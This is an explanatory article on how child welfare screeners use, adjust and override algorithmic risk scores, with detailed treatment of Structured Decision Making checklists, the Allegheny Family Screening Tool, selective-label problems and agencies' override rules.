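# Caseworker Discretion and Overrides of Algorithmic Screening in Child Welfare and Social Services

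## What does a child welfare screener decide, and what is a risk score meant to add?

Algorithmic screening in child welfare uses a computed risk score to help public employees decide which allegations of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score comes from a formula that analysts fitted to past cases. Agencies usually treat the score as advice that workers may depart from, and a decision that does so is called an override. Discretion is the freedom that rules and supervisors leave a worker to decide a case on its particulars. Other social services use similar methods. Some employment offices profile jobseekers, and some housing programs rank homeless people for scarce apartments. Researchers and agencies disagree about whether letting workers overrule the formula corrects its mistakes or adds to them.

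### From a phone call to a court order

In the United States, the process starts with a referral, a report to a child protection agency that a child may be abused or neglected. State laws require teachers, police officers, doctors and many others to report suspected maltreatment. Professionals made 70.9 percent of the reports that agencies accepted, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the federal government's annual count.

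The screener, the hotline worker who handles the call, decides or recommends whether to send the referral for investigation (screen it in) or close it without one (screen it out). The screener considers whether the allegation would meet the state's legal definition of maltreatment, whether there is enough information to act on, and whether the matter belongs to another authority, such as the police or a tribe. The screener does not determine whether anyone hurt the child.

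Who makes the screening decision varies from place to place. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides, though in some cases a supervisor must approve the decision. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied in *Better Together* (2025), a hotline worker writes down the allegation, and most referrals then wait for a meeting on the next weekday morning. A team of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, reviews the referrals at that meeting. One member looks up a data source while another types the main points into a shared document. *Sibyl* (2021), which includes observations of such meetings in a Colorado county, describes reviews of five to ten minutes, with a decision after one or two minutes of discussion. If a child is in immediate danger, a supervisor can send the referral to investigation without waiting for the team.

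The screener works from the caller's account and the agency's databases, before anyone from the agency has visited the family about the new allegation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that call workers in Allegheny County can look up demographics, criminal history and earlier child welfare contact for the children and adults on a referral. These records contain hundreds of data elements, which few people could use systematically on every call.

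After a screen-in, a different worker usually takes over. In 2023, the average time from referral to first face-to-face contact was 102 hours across 44 states, though states often want urgent cases seen within 24 hours. The investigator talks to the parents, often to the child, and sometimes to doctors or teachers, and then makes a finding. "Substantiated" typically means that the investigator believes maltreatment, as state law defines it, took place. A case is "unsubstantiated" if the evidence fell short or the events did not fit the definition. Some states put lower-risk families on a separate track, called alternative response, in which a worker assesses the family's needs and makes no finding about maltreatment.

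The agency then decides whether to open a case and keep working with the family. Under Humboldt County Department of Health and Human Services' *Opening Cases* (2025), a policy from northern California, the investigating social worker completes safety and risk assessments, consults a case-opening matrix and reviews the result with a supervisor. For a tribal child, a representative of the tribe also takes part. Many families get only an offer of voluntary services. If a family at higher risk refuses them, the agency can go to juvenile court, as the Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020) explains. A judge either orders placement, which is the removal of a child from home into foster or other out-of-home care, or reviews an emergency removal the agency has already made.

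In federal fiscal year 2024, agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children, and screened in 47.1 percent of them. They identified 532,228 children as victims. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on these federal figures from a blog skeptical of recent efforts to scale back child protection, notes that the share screened in was 57.6 percent in 2017. Some states attribute the drop to centralized hotlines and more structured screening, so it does not necessarily mean that fewer children are in danger.

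The total is an estimate because several states do not report the calls they close. The Child Welfare League of America's fact sheet *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives a lower figure of 4,087,496, which appears to leave those calls out. States also differ in what they count. Vermont recorded 169.1 referrals per 1,000 children and Hawaii 19.2, partly because Vermont's hotline also takes calls about truancy and delinquency.

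Few of these calls end in placement. In the Children's Bureau's 2023 data, a removal followed roughly 4 percent of the times an agency investigated or assessed a child.

### Two ways to be wrong

A screener can close a call about a child in danger or send an investigator to a family that does not need one.

The first error harms the child. Grimon and Mills calculate, from California investigations between 2014 and 2019, that most children confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated. In the worst cases, the child dies. The Children's Bureau estimates that abuse or neglect killed 2,000 children in 2023, 44 percent of them under a year old, though that count includes children no one had ever reported.

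The second error affects both the parents and the child. An official with the power to seek the child's removal comes to the home, asks about the family's private life and may question the child alone. If the finding goes against a parent, the state may add the parent's name to a registry that employers' background checks for jobs with children can include. Grimon and Mills cite an estimate that 37 percent of American children go through an investigation before adulthood. Of the children who received an investigation or alternative response in 2024, 15.8 percent counted as victims and 56.2 percent had an unsubstantiated finding. An unsubstantiated finding doesn't necessarily mean the investigation was needless. Child Welfare Monitor points to research in which a hotline report by itself predicted later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated report did.

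An agency that lowers its threshold for investigating calls misses fewer children but intrudes on more families. Staffing also limits how many calls it can investigate. Allegheny County has the resources to screen in about 40 percent of its calls, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). When the number of investigations is fixed, each needless one takes the place of a visit another child needed, so the agency can reduce both errors only by sorting calls better. A risk score is meant to improve that sorting.

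### The case for a formula and the case for a worker

The argument for risk scores goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts using their own judgment. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts using weights that come from past cases. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict the same outcome, such as success in training or reoffending. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. Later reviews in medicine and psychology found much the same.

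The usual explanation is that a rule gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while people tire, give too much weight to a vivid detail and seldom learn how their predictions turned out. Hotline screeners face all of these problems. They have long records to read in little time, and they may never hear of a family again after closing a call. These problems make a risk score appealing to agencies. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using them.

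Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg, the observer should ignore the formula. An override in child welfare often rests on a similar claim, that the worker knows something decisive that the formula leaves out. Meehl advised making such exceptions very rarely, because experts tend to think they have found one when they haven't.

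Meehl's result applies only partly to screening. It concerns predictions of an outcome that someone later checks, and a screener does more than predict. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a recent investigation, the agency's resources and the content of the call are all legitimate considerations in deciding whether to investigate. A worker who believes the score can therefore still have good reason to decide against it.

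The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of why such workers keep their discretion. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have too many cases and too little time. Lipsky argued that their individual decisions and the shortcuts they invent add up to the policy that citizens experience, whatever the statute says. Legislatures cannot abolish this discretion, because the situations are too varied for rules written in advance and the public wants some human judgment from the people who handle them. Lipsky also recognized that discretion allows workers to ration their effort, favor easy clients and fall back on stereotypes. An agency that gives its screeners a risk score must therefore decide how much freedom to leave them. Requiring them to follow the score discards what they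 heard on the phone, but the score may change nothing if they are entirely free to ignore it.

### What counts as an override

The tools that agencies give workers are built in different ways. A consensus checklist lists the factors that a group of experts agreed were important, and any weights also rest on their judgment. An actuarial instrument is also a short checklist that a worker fills in, but its items and weights come from a statistical study of past case outcomes. Structured Decision Making, a widely used family of child protection assessments, includes one. A predictive risk model computes a score automatically from administrative records, without a form for the worker to fill in. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Another, used in the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, gives each referral a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the child's chance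 of placement within two years.

Disagreements are easier to count when a computer calculates the score from records than when a worker fills out a checklist. A worker who disagrees with a checklist's likely result can answer an item more generously, which changes the total without any visible override. A screener can't adjust a computed score this way, so any disagreement has to appear in the screening decision.

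A screener can override a risk score only if a rule ties the score to an action, such as investigating every referral above a certain score. The Colorado county had no such rule, and its teams did not have to consult the tool, so a researcher counting overrides there would first have to choose a cut-off. An upward override treats a referral as more serious than its score suggests, for example by sending a low-scoring family for investigation, while a downward override closes a high-scoring referral. Upward overrides risk a needless investigation, and downward overrides risk missing a child in danger. An overall override rate combines the two, so it gives little information about who bears the risk.

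### The outcomes nobody observes

It is hard to check whether overrides were right by looking at what happened next, because the outcome that would settle the question is recorded only for cases in which the agency acted. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

If screeners send 40 of 100 referrals for investigation and close the other 60, and 8 of the investigations end in placement, the agency knows that 20 percent of the families it investigated lost a child to foster care. It does not know what investigating the other 60 would have led to. Investigating all 100 could in principle have led to anywhere from 8 to 68 placements. The true figure is presumably near the bottom of that range, since screeners tend to close the calls that worry them least. But that presumption relies on the same screener judgment that is being evaluated.

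The same gap affects the model. Let *X* be the facts in the records, *D* = 1 a decision to investigate, and *Y* = 1 a placement. A model fitted to the 40 investigated cases estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of placement among families with those records *that a screener chose to investigate*. A screener with a new call needs the chance of placement for any family with those records, if the agency investigated it. The two chances would be the same if screeners picked cases at random, but screeners respond to what the caller says, which is not among the model's inputs. Suppose two families have identical records, but one caller describes a large bruise on a toddler and the other describes shouting. The screener investigates only the first family, and the child goes into foster care. The second family never enters the data. A model fitted to cases like these will overstate the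 danger for families with that record.

A standard correction for samples of this kind is to give extra weight to the investigated cases that most resemble the uninvestigated ones. This works only if every type of case has some chance of being investigated. If experienced screeners always close a certain type of call, there are no investigated examples to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the correction often fails for this reason, even when the records contain everything the workers knew. The problem is worse when workers know more than the records show. For that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values, and needs further assumptions to narrow it to a single figure.

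Suppose a screener makes a downward override by closing a referral that scored 19 out of 20, and no placement follows. This is little evidence that the decision was right, because without an investigation a placement was unlikely however dangerous the home was. An analyst who studies only investigated cases will miss this decision, and one who treats "no placement" as "no harm" will count it as a success.

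An upward override at least produces an outcome, but that outcome is hard to interpret. If the screener investigates a family with a score of 3 and the child stays at home, the visit may have been needless, or it may have got the parents help in time. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that the decision to investigate can itself change the likelihood of the outcome that the model predicts.

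Researchers can partly check screening decisions by following outcomes that do not depend on the screener's choice. *Trends and Re-Referral Trajectories Among Screened-out Children* (Cepuran, Heaton and Harison, 2026) tracks which children are reported to the hotline again after an agency has closed a call about them, although a second call shows only that somebody was worried again. Grimon and Mills use hospital records, which cover injured children whether or not anyone investigated their families. If a child whose call was closed is later treated in hospital for a suspicious injury, that is strong evidence of danger at home, but researchers can only guess whether an investigation would have prevented the injury.

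## How have caseworkers used and overridden scored checklists?

Much of the research on overriding checklists concerns the family risk assessment in Structured Decision Making (SDM). *What Counts?* (Bosk, 2016), an interview study of child protection workers, reports that more than 30 states have adopted SDM. The risk assessment comes after the hotline call. In California, the worker who investigated the family completes it within 30 days of first meeting them, after assessing whether the child is safe and reaching a conclusion about the allegation. The result helps the agency decide whether to open a case or close the file. By then the worker has been in the home, talked to the parents and probably formed an opinion of the family, which affects how they use the form.

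### From answers to a risk level

The National Council on Crime and Delinquency (NCCD), the nonprofit that developed SDM and is now called Evident Change, built California's checklist from past cases. Its research summary, *SDM Evidence Base* (NCCD, 2012), describes a study of 2,511 California families with substantiated maltreatment in 1995. The researchers used the findings to build an instrument for identifying high-risk families.

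The checklist produces two scores, a neglect index and an abuse index, because the characteristics associated with repeated neglect differ from those associated with later violence. Each answer can add points to one index, both or neither. The worker totals each index and converts each total into a risk level, and the family receives the higher level.

The cut-offs vary from place to place. The manual for South Australia's version (NCCD, 2021) uses the same cut-offs for both indices: a total from −3 to 1 means low risk, 2 to 4 moderate, and 5 or more high. Totals can be negative, so some answers must subtract points. California has a fourth level, very high.

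Suppose a neighbor reports a mother for leaving a one-year-old and a five-year-old alone for an evening. The family and the points below are invented, but the cut-offs are South Australia's.

| Item | Worker's answer | Neglect points | Abuse points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current allegation is neglect | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier neglect investigations | Two | 2 | 0 |
| Youngest child is under two | Yes | 1 | 0 |
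| Earlier injury to a child from abuse | No | 0 | −1 |
| Domestic violence in the past year | No | 0 | 0 |
| Parent has a mental health problem | No | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **−1** |

The neglect total of 4 falls in the moderate range and the abuse total of −1 in the low range, so the family's scored risk level is moderate. The worker does not add or average the two totals, so a low abuse total does not offset the neglect total.

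The last item in the table requires judgment. The mother looked exhausted and cried during the interview, but she has no diagnosis, and the worker answered no. A colleague might have answered yes, which would have added a point for neglect, raising the total to 5 and placing the family at high risk.

SDM forms come with written definitions that are supposed to keep workers from diverging in this way, and some evidence suggests that they help. NCCD's summary cites a 2004 evaluation in Minnesota by Loman and Siegel, who asked workers to rate families from written descriptions and found that the workers tended to use the form consistently. But a written description gives every worker the same facts, and on a real visit workers also differ in what they ask and notice.

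In California, the risk level changes the recommended action only if the worker has judged the home safe in a separate assessment. If a danger remains, or the child is safe only under a plan agreed with the family, the state's guide recommends opening a case at every risk level. If the home is safe, it recommends closing low-risk and moderate-risk referrals. At the two higher levels, it recommends either opening a case or referring the family to services. Under a guide like this, the answer about the mother's mental health could decide whether the agency closes the referral.

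According to California's guidance for workers, the form places a family in a group whose members have come back to the agency's attention at higher or lower rates, and does not predict what that particular family will do. This is true of any actuarial instrument, but the agency still has to make a decision about one family.

### Raising the level but not lowering it

After scoring the form, the worker considers two kinds of override. A policy override applies when the agency has decided in advance that certain facts put a family at the top risk level whatever its score. South Australia's manual lists four such conditions:

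- sexual abuse where the perpetrator may still have access to the child
- a non-accidental injury to a child under three
- a severe non-accidental injury to a child of any age
- the death of a child, now or in the past, through a caregiver's abuse or neglect

California also has four policy overrides. Each moves the family to very high risk, and a supervisor must approve it.

A worker can make a discretionary override when they judge that the score is too low. For example, the worker might learn that the mother's violent former partner is about to leave prison and plans to move back in, a risk that no item on the form covers. In California, the worker can then raise the risk level by one step, such as from moderate to high. The worker must write down the reasons, and a supervisor must approve this override too.

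Workers in California cannot use an override to lower the risk level at this stage. Many other versions of SDM have the same restriction, though they often allow a reduction at a later reassessment, when the worker has known the family for months. The restriction makes some sense as a guard against missing a child in danger. Workers with too many cases have a reason to want lower scores, because the cases they can close are those of low-risk families.

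Bosk argues that the restriction makes the opposite error more likely. In the system Bosk studied, state policy tied the risk score to what happened next in a case and gave workers no formal way to reduce it. The form recorded whether a risk factor was present, but not how it related to the current complaint. A family could score as high risk because it had many children and many past complaints, or because a parent had suffered abuse in childhood. Bosk concluded that the system probably overestimated risk and might lead to the removal of children who could have stayed safely at home. Bosk recommended that workers be able to raise or lower the risk level, with a committee of experts reviewing their requests.

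Bosk drew on observation, state policy documents and 35 interviews with workers. This evidence explains how overestimation could happen, but it can't establish how many families were affected. The second part of the argument also has a problem, because past complaints may predict future ones even when they are unrelated to the present allegation, and actuarial forms are designed to use such patterns. Leaving those items out could make the score less accurate. A parent could still reasonably object that it is unfair to base a decision on old complaints or on the parent's own childhood, even if doing so improves prediction.

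Workers who can't lower the score can sometimes decline to act on it. California asks the worker to record what the agency did and explain any departure from the recommendation. Accepted reasons for not opening a high-risk case include that the family refused voluntary services and the agency will not go to court, or that the worker has already connected the family with help in the community. Kentucky's policy, *C2.12 Structured Decision Making Safety and Risk Assessments*, allows workers to leave some high-risk and very high-risk cases unopened if their clinical assessment shows significant progress on historical risk factors. These decisions are effectively downward overrides, but the risk level stays the same, so a researcher who counts only the override boxes on the forms will miss them.

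States differ in how closely they require workers to follow the score. Bosk and Feely (2020), in *The goldilocks problem*, compared two states' policies for the SDM risk assessment and argued that variation in its use did not start with individual workers. They traced part of the variation to the instrument itself, which combines statistical and clinical decision-making but offers very little guidance on the conflict between them.

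### Did overridden levels predict better than the scores?

The main evidence comes from California. Johnson (2011), in *The validity and utility of the California Family Risk Assessment*, followed 7,685 abuse and neglect reports from five counties for two years to see which families had further substantiated maltreatment. Workers had completed the forms as part of their regular work, so the study tested the checklist as agencies used it.

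*Effectiveness of California's Child Welfare Structured Decision-Making (SDM) Model* (Johnson, 2004), a report on 7,685 California families, found that later maltreatment rose with the checklist score among families that had not received effective services. The pattern held across racial and ethnic groups and communities of different sizes.

The checklist was far from precise, however. In California, its area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of this kind of accuracy, was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen family with later maltreatment had a higher score than a randomly chosen family without it, counting a tie as half. A coin flip would give 0.5 and a perfect instrument 1. A regional pilot in the Netherlands adopted the checklist anyway, because it was short and easy to adapt and the organizers knew of no suitable alternative that did better in everyday practice.

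California's workers overrode the form in only 114 of the 7,685 cases, or 1.5 percent. In the best-known test of overrides, Johnson compared the form's rating with the worker's rating for each of those 114 cases. The form's ratings still predicted later maltreatment better than chance. The workers' ratings did not, and NCCD's summary describes them as "invalid."

This result reflects poorly on the workers because they had picked out these cases themselves, presumably believing that the form missed something important, as in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. If workers were good at spotting such exceptions, they should have outperformed the form in these cases.

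Still, 114 cases may be too few to distinguish slight skill from none. Upward overrides are also hard to judge by their outcomes, because services that prevent further maltreatment make the override look like a mistake. Monthly visits can have the opposite effect, since the caseworker may notice and substantiate problems that would have gone unseen in a closed case. Johnson's comparison can't separate these effects from the workers' judgment.

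It also does not test Bosk's proposal. Under California's rules, workers could use a discretionary override only to raise the risk level, so the 114 cases provide almost no evidence about whether workers would be right when they wanted to lower it. Workers might be better at recognizing a family that is safer than its record suggests than one that is more dangerous, or they might be worse, particularly if a heavy caseload gave them a reason to hope the family was safer.

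Evaluations in other states have focused on the scores. In Minnesota, Loman and Siegel found that families had more new reports at each higher risk level. The form was more accurate for Southeast Asian families than for the sample as a whole, and less accurate for American Indian families. Overrides could help more where the form classifies families poorly, but California's 114 overrides are too few to test this for each group. In 2006, NCCD's own researchers did another Minnesota study, which led to a new version of the form.

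NCCD has a stake in these findings, and its staff wrote several of the studies in its summary. In one of them, a 2000 comparison by Baird and Wagner, an actuarial form classified families more accurately than two consensus checklists did. The evaluations by Johnson and by Loman and Siegel are better evidence because they came from outside NCCD.

### Deciding first and scoring afterwards

Johnson found an override rate of 1.5 percent, and also found that workers provided in-home services more often to families with higher scores. These findings could mean that workers trusted the form, or that they made up their minds first and then answered the questions to match.

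In the example above, a worker who thinks the mother needs help can get the family to high risk by requesting a discretionary override, which means writing a justification and persuading a supervisor. The worker can also answer yes to the question about mental health, which is quicker and doesn't show up in the file as an override. A worker who wants a *lower* level can't request an override and can only get that level from the form by choosing milder answers. A rule meant to stop workers from lowering risk levels may therefore lead them to do so without a supervisor noticing.

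Fieldwork in Queensland, Australia, gives reason to doubt that low override rates mean workers trust the tools. In *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2010), Gillingham and Humphreys reported on ethnographic research into how workers used four SDM tools at intake and investigation. The workers did not use the tools as the designers had intended. The researchers also concluded that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise, which is a serious criticism because the system relies on experienced workers to notice when a score is wrong.

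Gillingham (2014) examined Queensland's version of the family risk assessment and found that it did not help workers make decisions. They saw it as "just another form to fill in." As a result, it failed to direct services to the children who most needed them. Workers will rarely override a form that plays no part in their decisions, because they have no reason to dispute its result.

The Queensland findings seem to conflict with Bosk's, since the score had too much influence over the case in one place and none in the other. Policy probably explains some of the difference. Workers have to take a score seriously or find a way around it when the state ties it to a course of action, but they can complete the form and move on when little depends on it. Neither body of fieldwork measures how often workers chose answers to get the result they wanted rather than to describe the family, so the share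 of such answers in a typical agency's files is unknown.

Adjusted answers also affect later versions of the instrument. California revalidates its risk assessment every five to seven years, using information from completed forms. If workers adjust their answers, analysts will fit the new weights partly to the workers' opinions. An open override records the original score, the worker's chosen level and the written reason separately, so someone can check later whether the score or the worker was more accurate.

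SDM's developers reply that they designed the form to allow overrides and never meant it to make the decision. They describe the score as one piece of information to consider alongside the family's perspective and the worker's judgment. They also say that the benefits depend on effective implementation. On this view, Queensland failed to introduce the tools properly, and the remedy is better training and closer supervision.

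Training may help, but probably not very much. In survey results presented in 2008, social workers who were more satisfied with their SDM training were slightly more likely to think that the tools improved their decisions (standardized coefficient 0.10). Longer service and frontline work had larger, negative associations with that view (−0.28 and −0.23). Workers with the most experience of families thus tended to think less of the tools, though a survey of opinions can't establish whether they were right. Poor implementation is also a limited defense of the tools, because Johnson's figures came from forms that ordinary workers had filled in and so already reflect any careless or shaded answers in those five counties. An agency deciding whether to adopt SDM should expect similar results unless it has good reason to think its own workers will use the form more faithfully.

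Agencies have continued to revise SDM. Evident Change's *SDM Version 3.5 Pending Updates* (2023) describes changes to California's assessments that were developed in workgroups with state officials, tribal representatives and county staff and were due to take effect in January 2024. North Carolina's current risk assessment dates from January 2025 (Evident Change, 2025). California is also building an SDM component into its new statewide case management system. The October planning roadmap from CWDS (2025), the state's child welfare technology program, scheduled that work to finish in December 2025. Oregon went back to SDM in 2022 after giving up a predictive risk model.

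## How is a predictive score computed, shown and made binding?

Workers do not supply the answers behind a predictive risk model's score, so they cannot slant them. How freely they can disagree with the score depends on choices the agency and its developers made before the call came in.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is the best-documented example. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, started using it in August 2016. It affects only some of the hotline's decisions, because Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever an allegation meets the state's definition of abuse. Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) analyzed 93,650 referrals, and 85 percent of them were referrals where screeners had this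 choice. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped build the tool.

### What the model predicts

After entering the details of a call, a screener clicks once and the software looks up every child and adult on the referral in Allegheny County's data warehouse. The first version of the tool drew on 21 sources, including child protection files, county jail bookings and records of publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). If the warehouse holds only basic details such as age and address for everyone involved, the tool gives no score. In April 2017, about 10 percent of referrals received no score.

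The first version made two predictions for each child. One model estimated the chance that the child would go into placement within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county closed the referral. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child on the referral.

The county dropped the second model, which predicted re-referral, in November 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that a high chance of another call might mean only that the parents were fighting over custody. Black children are also more overrepresented in calls to the hotline than at any later stage, so a model that predicts calls tends to carry that imbalance into its scores. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injured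 children, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model.

Placement is also an imperfect target. The county defends it on the grounds that a judge orders placement after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome reasonably independent of the agency. *The Devil is in the Details*, a critical audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) based on county data, instead describes the tool as predicting the agency's own future actions. Both descriptions are partly right, since a judge can refuse a removal but rules only on the families that the agency brings to court. The county's web page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* adds confusion by describing the score as the likelihood of "harm" within two years. The model was fitted to placement, and a child can suffer harm without entering foster care.

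Vaithianathan and colleagues checked whether the scores track real danger by linking referrals to records from the children's hospital that most local families use. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury, compared with other referred children. The developers also tested cancer as a placebo, because a family's child welfare history should not predict it. Across all children, the link with cancer was weak enough to be chance. But among non-Black children, the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injury in the same group. The scores may partly reflect poorer health or heavier hospital use, at least for non-Black children, so the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies abuse-related risk "only" is too strong.

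### How the weights come about

The developers built the second version from 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one referral between April 2010 and July 2014. Because of the selective labels problem, they could fit the model only to the 45,801 records from referrals that the county had investigated.

The model turns a child's records into a probability *p* of placement:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ))

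Each *x* is a fact from the records, such as the number of referrals in the past year or whether a parent has been in the county jail. Each *b* is the weight for that fact. A positive weight raises the probability and a negative one lowers it.

The first version used ordinary logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best fit the past cases. With hundreds of overlapping facts, this method can mistake coincidences for patterns. The second version uses a variant called LASSO, which minimizes

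misfit to past cases + λ × (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … + |*b*ₖ|).

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so a fact that adds little ends up with a weight of exactly zero. A larger λ removes more facts. The developers tried a range of values and chose the largest one that kept accuracy within a small margin of the best. This left 126 of the 451 candidate variables.

On cases held back from fitting, the LASSO model had an AUC of 0.76. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.64 on the same data, and two more complex methods that combine hundreds of decision trees did no better than LASSO. The developers chose LASSO partly because staff can check a list of weights more easily than a thousand linked trees. The county now estimates that the first version of the model had an AUC of about 0.70. The higher figure reported earlier, 0.77 to 0.78, came from a test in which some children had siblings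 in the data used to fit the model.

The California checklist's AUC of 0.63 isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on different families and for a different outcome. A trial model for California, designed like Allegheny's, allows a fairer comparison (results summarized in Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Of the children the model ranked in the top 7 percent, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, against 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the SDM checklist rated highest. The model's group also had more substantiated abuse, 33.0 percent against 12.8 percent. These figures come from the model's developers, but the gap is large. California still dropped its plan for such a tool, partly over worries about racial equity.

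The variables also changed between versions. The second version dropped public benefit records because the county's current data no longer matched the data used to fit the model. It also dropped most of the mental health variables after agencies changed how they classified diagnoses. It added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the type of allegation. The county had originally left out the allegation type, reasoning that screeners could weigh it themselves alongside the model's estimate of long-term risk. Including it gave staff more confidence in the score but made overrides harder to reason about, because a screener who raises a case over alleged drug use may now be counting something that the score already includes.

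### From a probability to a single number

The screener never sees the probability. The developers rank the children in the test data by their probabilities and divide them into 20 equal groups, one for each score. A child scores 20 if their probability falls within the range of the top 5 percent.

The score therefore ranks a child against referrals made between 2010 and 2014. If the families on today's calls have longer records than families did then, more than 5 percent of today's children will score 20. In the test data, around 55 percent of the children who scored 20 entered placement within two years, so a screener who takes a 20 to mean that placement is nearly certain will be wrong almost half the time.

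The tool then uses the highest of the children's scores as the family's score, which raises the scores of families with several children. The scale is built so that 15 percent of individual children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 28 percent of families with two children (1 − 0.85²) and 39 percent of those with three (1 − 0.85³) would have at least one such child. Siblings share parents and much of their history, so the real increase is smaller. The ACLU's audit found that using the highest score also widened the racial gap at the top of the scale, even between households of the same size.

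The county uses the highest score because its policy, which is older than the tool, requires staff to assess every child on a referral, not only the alleged victim. It makes sense to investigate if any child may be in danger, but the screener can't tell from a single number which child's score it is.

The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the youngest. The 15-year-old's estimated chance of placement is between the 85th and 90th percentiles of the test data, while the 5-year-old's is between the 20th and 25th. The family's score is 18, the highest of the three, so a call about a child with a low score becomes a high-risk referral. The table shows how small changes to this family would alter the result under the rules the county published in April 2024.

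| Family | Highest score | What the screener sees | Preset decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 18 | High-risk label, no number | Investigate |
| Oldest child scores 17 | 17 | The number 17 | None |
| Oldest child scores 12 | 12 | The number 12 | None, because one child is under 7 |
| Oldest child scores 12 and youngest is 7 | 12 | Low-risk label, no number | Close |

A one-point difference in the oldest child's score determines whether an investigation is preset or left entirely to discretion. If the oldest child were 17 instead of 15 and the scores stayed the same, the result in the first row would not change, because the rule requires a child under 16 in the household, who need not be the child with the high score.

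### Defaults, labels and overrides

The county calls the preset decisions protocols. Under the high-risk protocol, the system selects "screen in" when the highest score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is younger than 16. Under the low-risk protocol, it selects "screen out" when the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7. In both cases, the screener sees a label instead of the number. For all other referrals, the screener sees the number on a bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20, with no recommendation.

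The rules have changed several times. In the first version, a placement score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" screen-in, though supervisors could override it and often did. The county wanted this threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. The second version, in November 2018, added the age condition, the current labels and the low-risk protocol. At first, a referral qualified for the protocol only if every child was at least 12 and the highest score was below 11, and only 4 percent of referrals did. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, an earlier working paper (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), puts the cut-off at below 10 and dates the switch to the present, wider rule to October 2019.

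A finding about "version 3" may concern either of two models, because sources use the name differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues use it for a model in place from July 2019. The ACLU uses it for a later model, which was running in 2023 and again included specific mental health diagnoses. The ACLU calls the model that the county was using in July 2021 "version 2.1."

Only a supervisor can override the default and close a high-risk referral, and the rules introduced with the second version require a written justification. Accounts differ on low-risk referrals. The county's 2024 paper describes supervisors overriding both defaults, but Rittenhouse and colleagues report that a screener can send a low-risk referral for investigation without a supervisor's approval. If they are right, closing a case against the tool's default takes more effort than opening one. The imbalance is greater in SDM's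 risk assessment in California, where workers cannot lower a risk level at all.

In the test data for the second version, slightly under half of the high-risk referrals ended in placement within two years, and those referrals accounted for just over half of all placements. Of the low-risk referrals, 7.6 percent ended in placement. So an agency that never allowed overrides of the presets would investigate many families whose children would stay at home anyway, and would close some calls about children whom a court would otherwise have removed.

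A default also works only if somebody runs the tool. In late 2017, during a staff shortage and a surge in calls, Allegheny's screeners began sorting referrals into three piles by how serious the allegation sounded. Some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile waited a week or two before anyone generated a score, which turned out to be high. Managers had not reported the problem, and the county admits it was lucky to notice. It now monitors how long each referral waits.

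### Where other agencies put the score

Other agencies have made different choices about who sees a score, whether it presets a decision and who may depart from it.

Two Colorado counties, Larimer (which Grimon and Mills studied) and Douglas, do not preset any decisions based on the score. A team in either county can close a referral that scored 19 without anyone having to explain why.

Los Angeles County and New York City use their models after the hotline has sent a family for investigation. In Los Angeles, the model flags complicated investigations for closer attention from supervisors. New York's severe harm model estimates the chance of substantiated physical or sexual abuse within the next 18 months, which the city uses to pick open cases for an extra quality review. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, reported in 2025 on how the model selects families for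 this review without their knowledge. In this design, a high score brings a second set of officials into the case, and they may press for a more cautious decision than the caseworker would have made alone. The score does not itself decide whether to investigate or remove a child.

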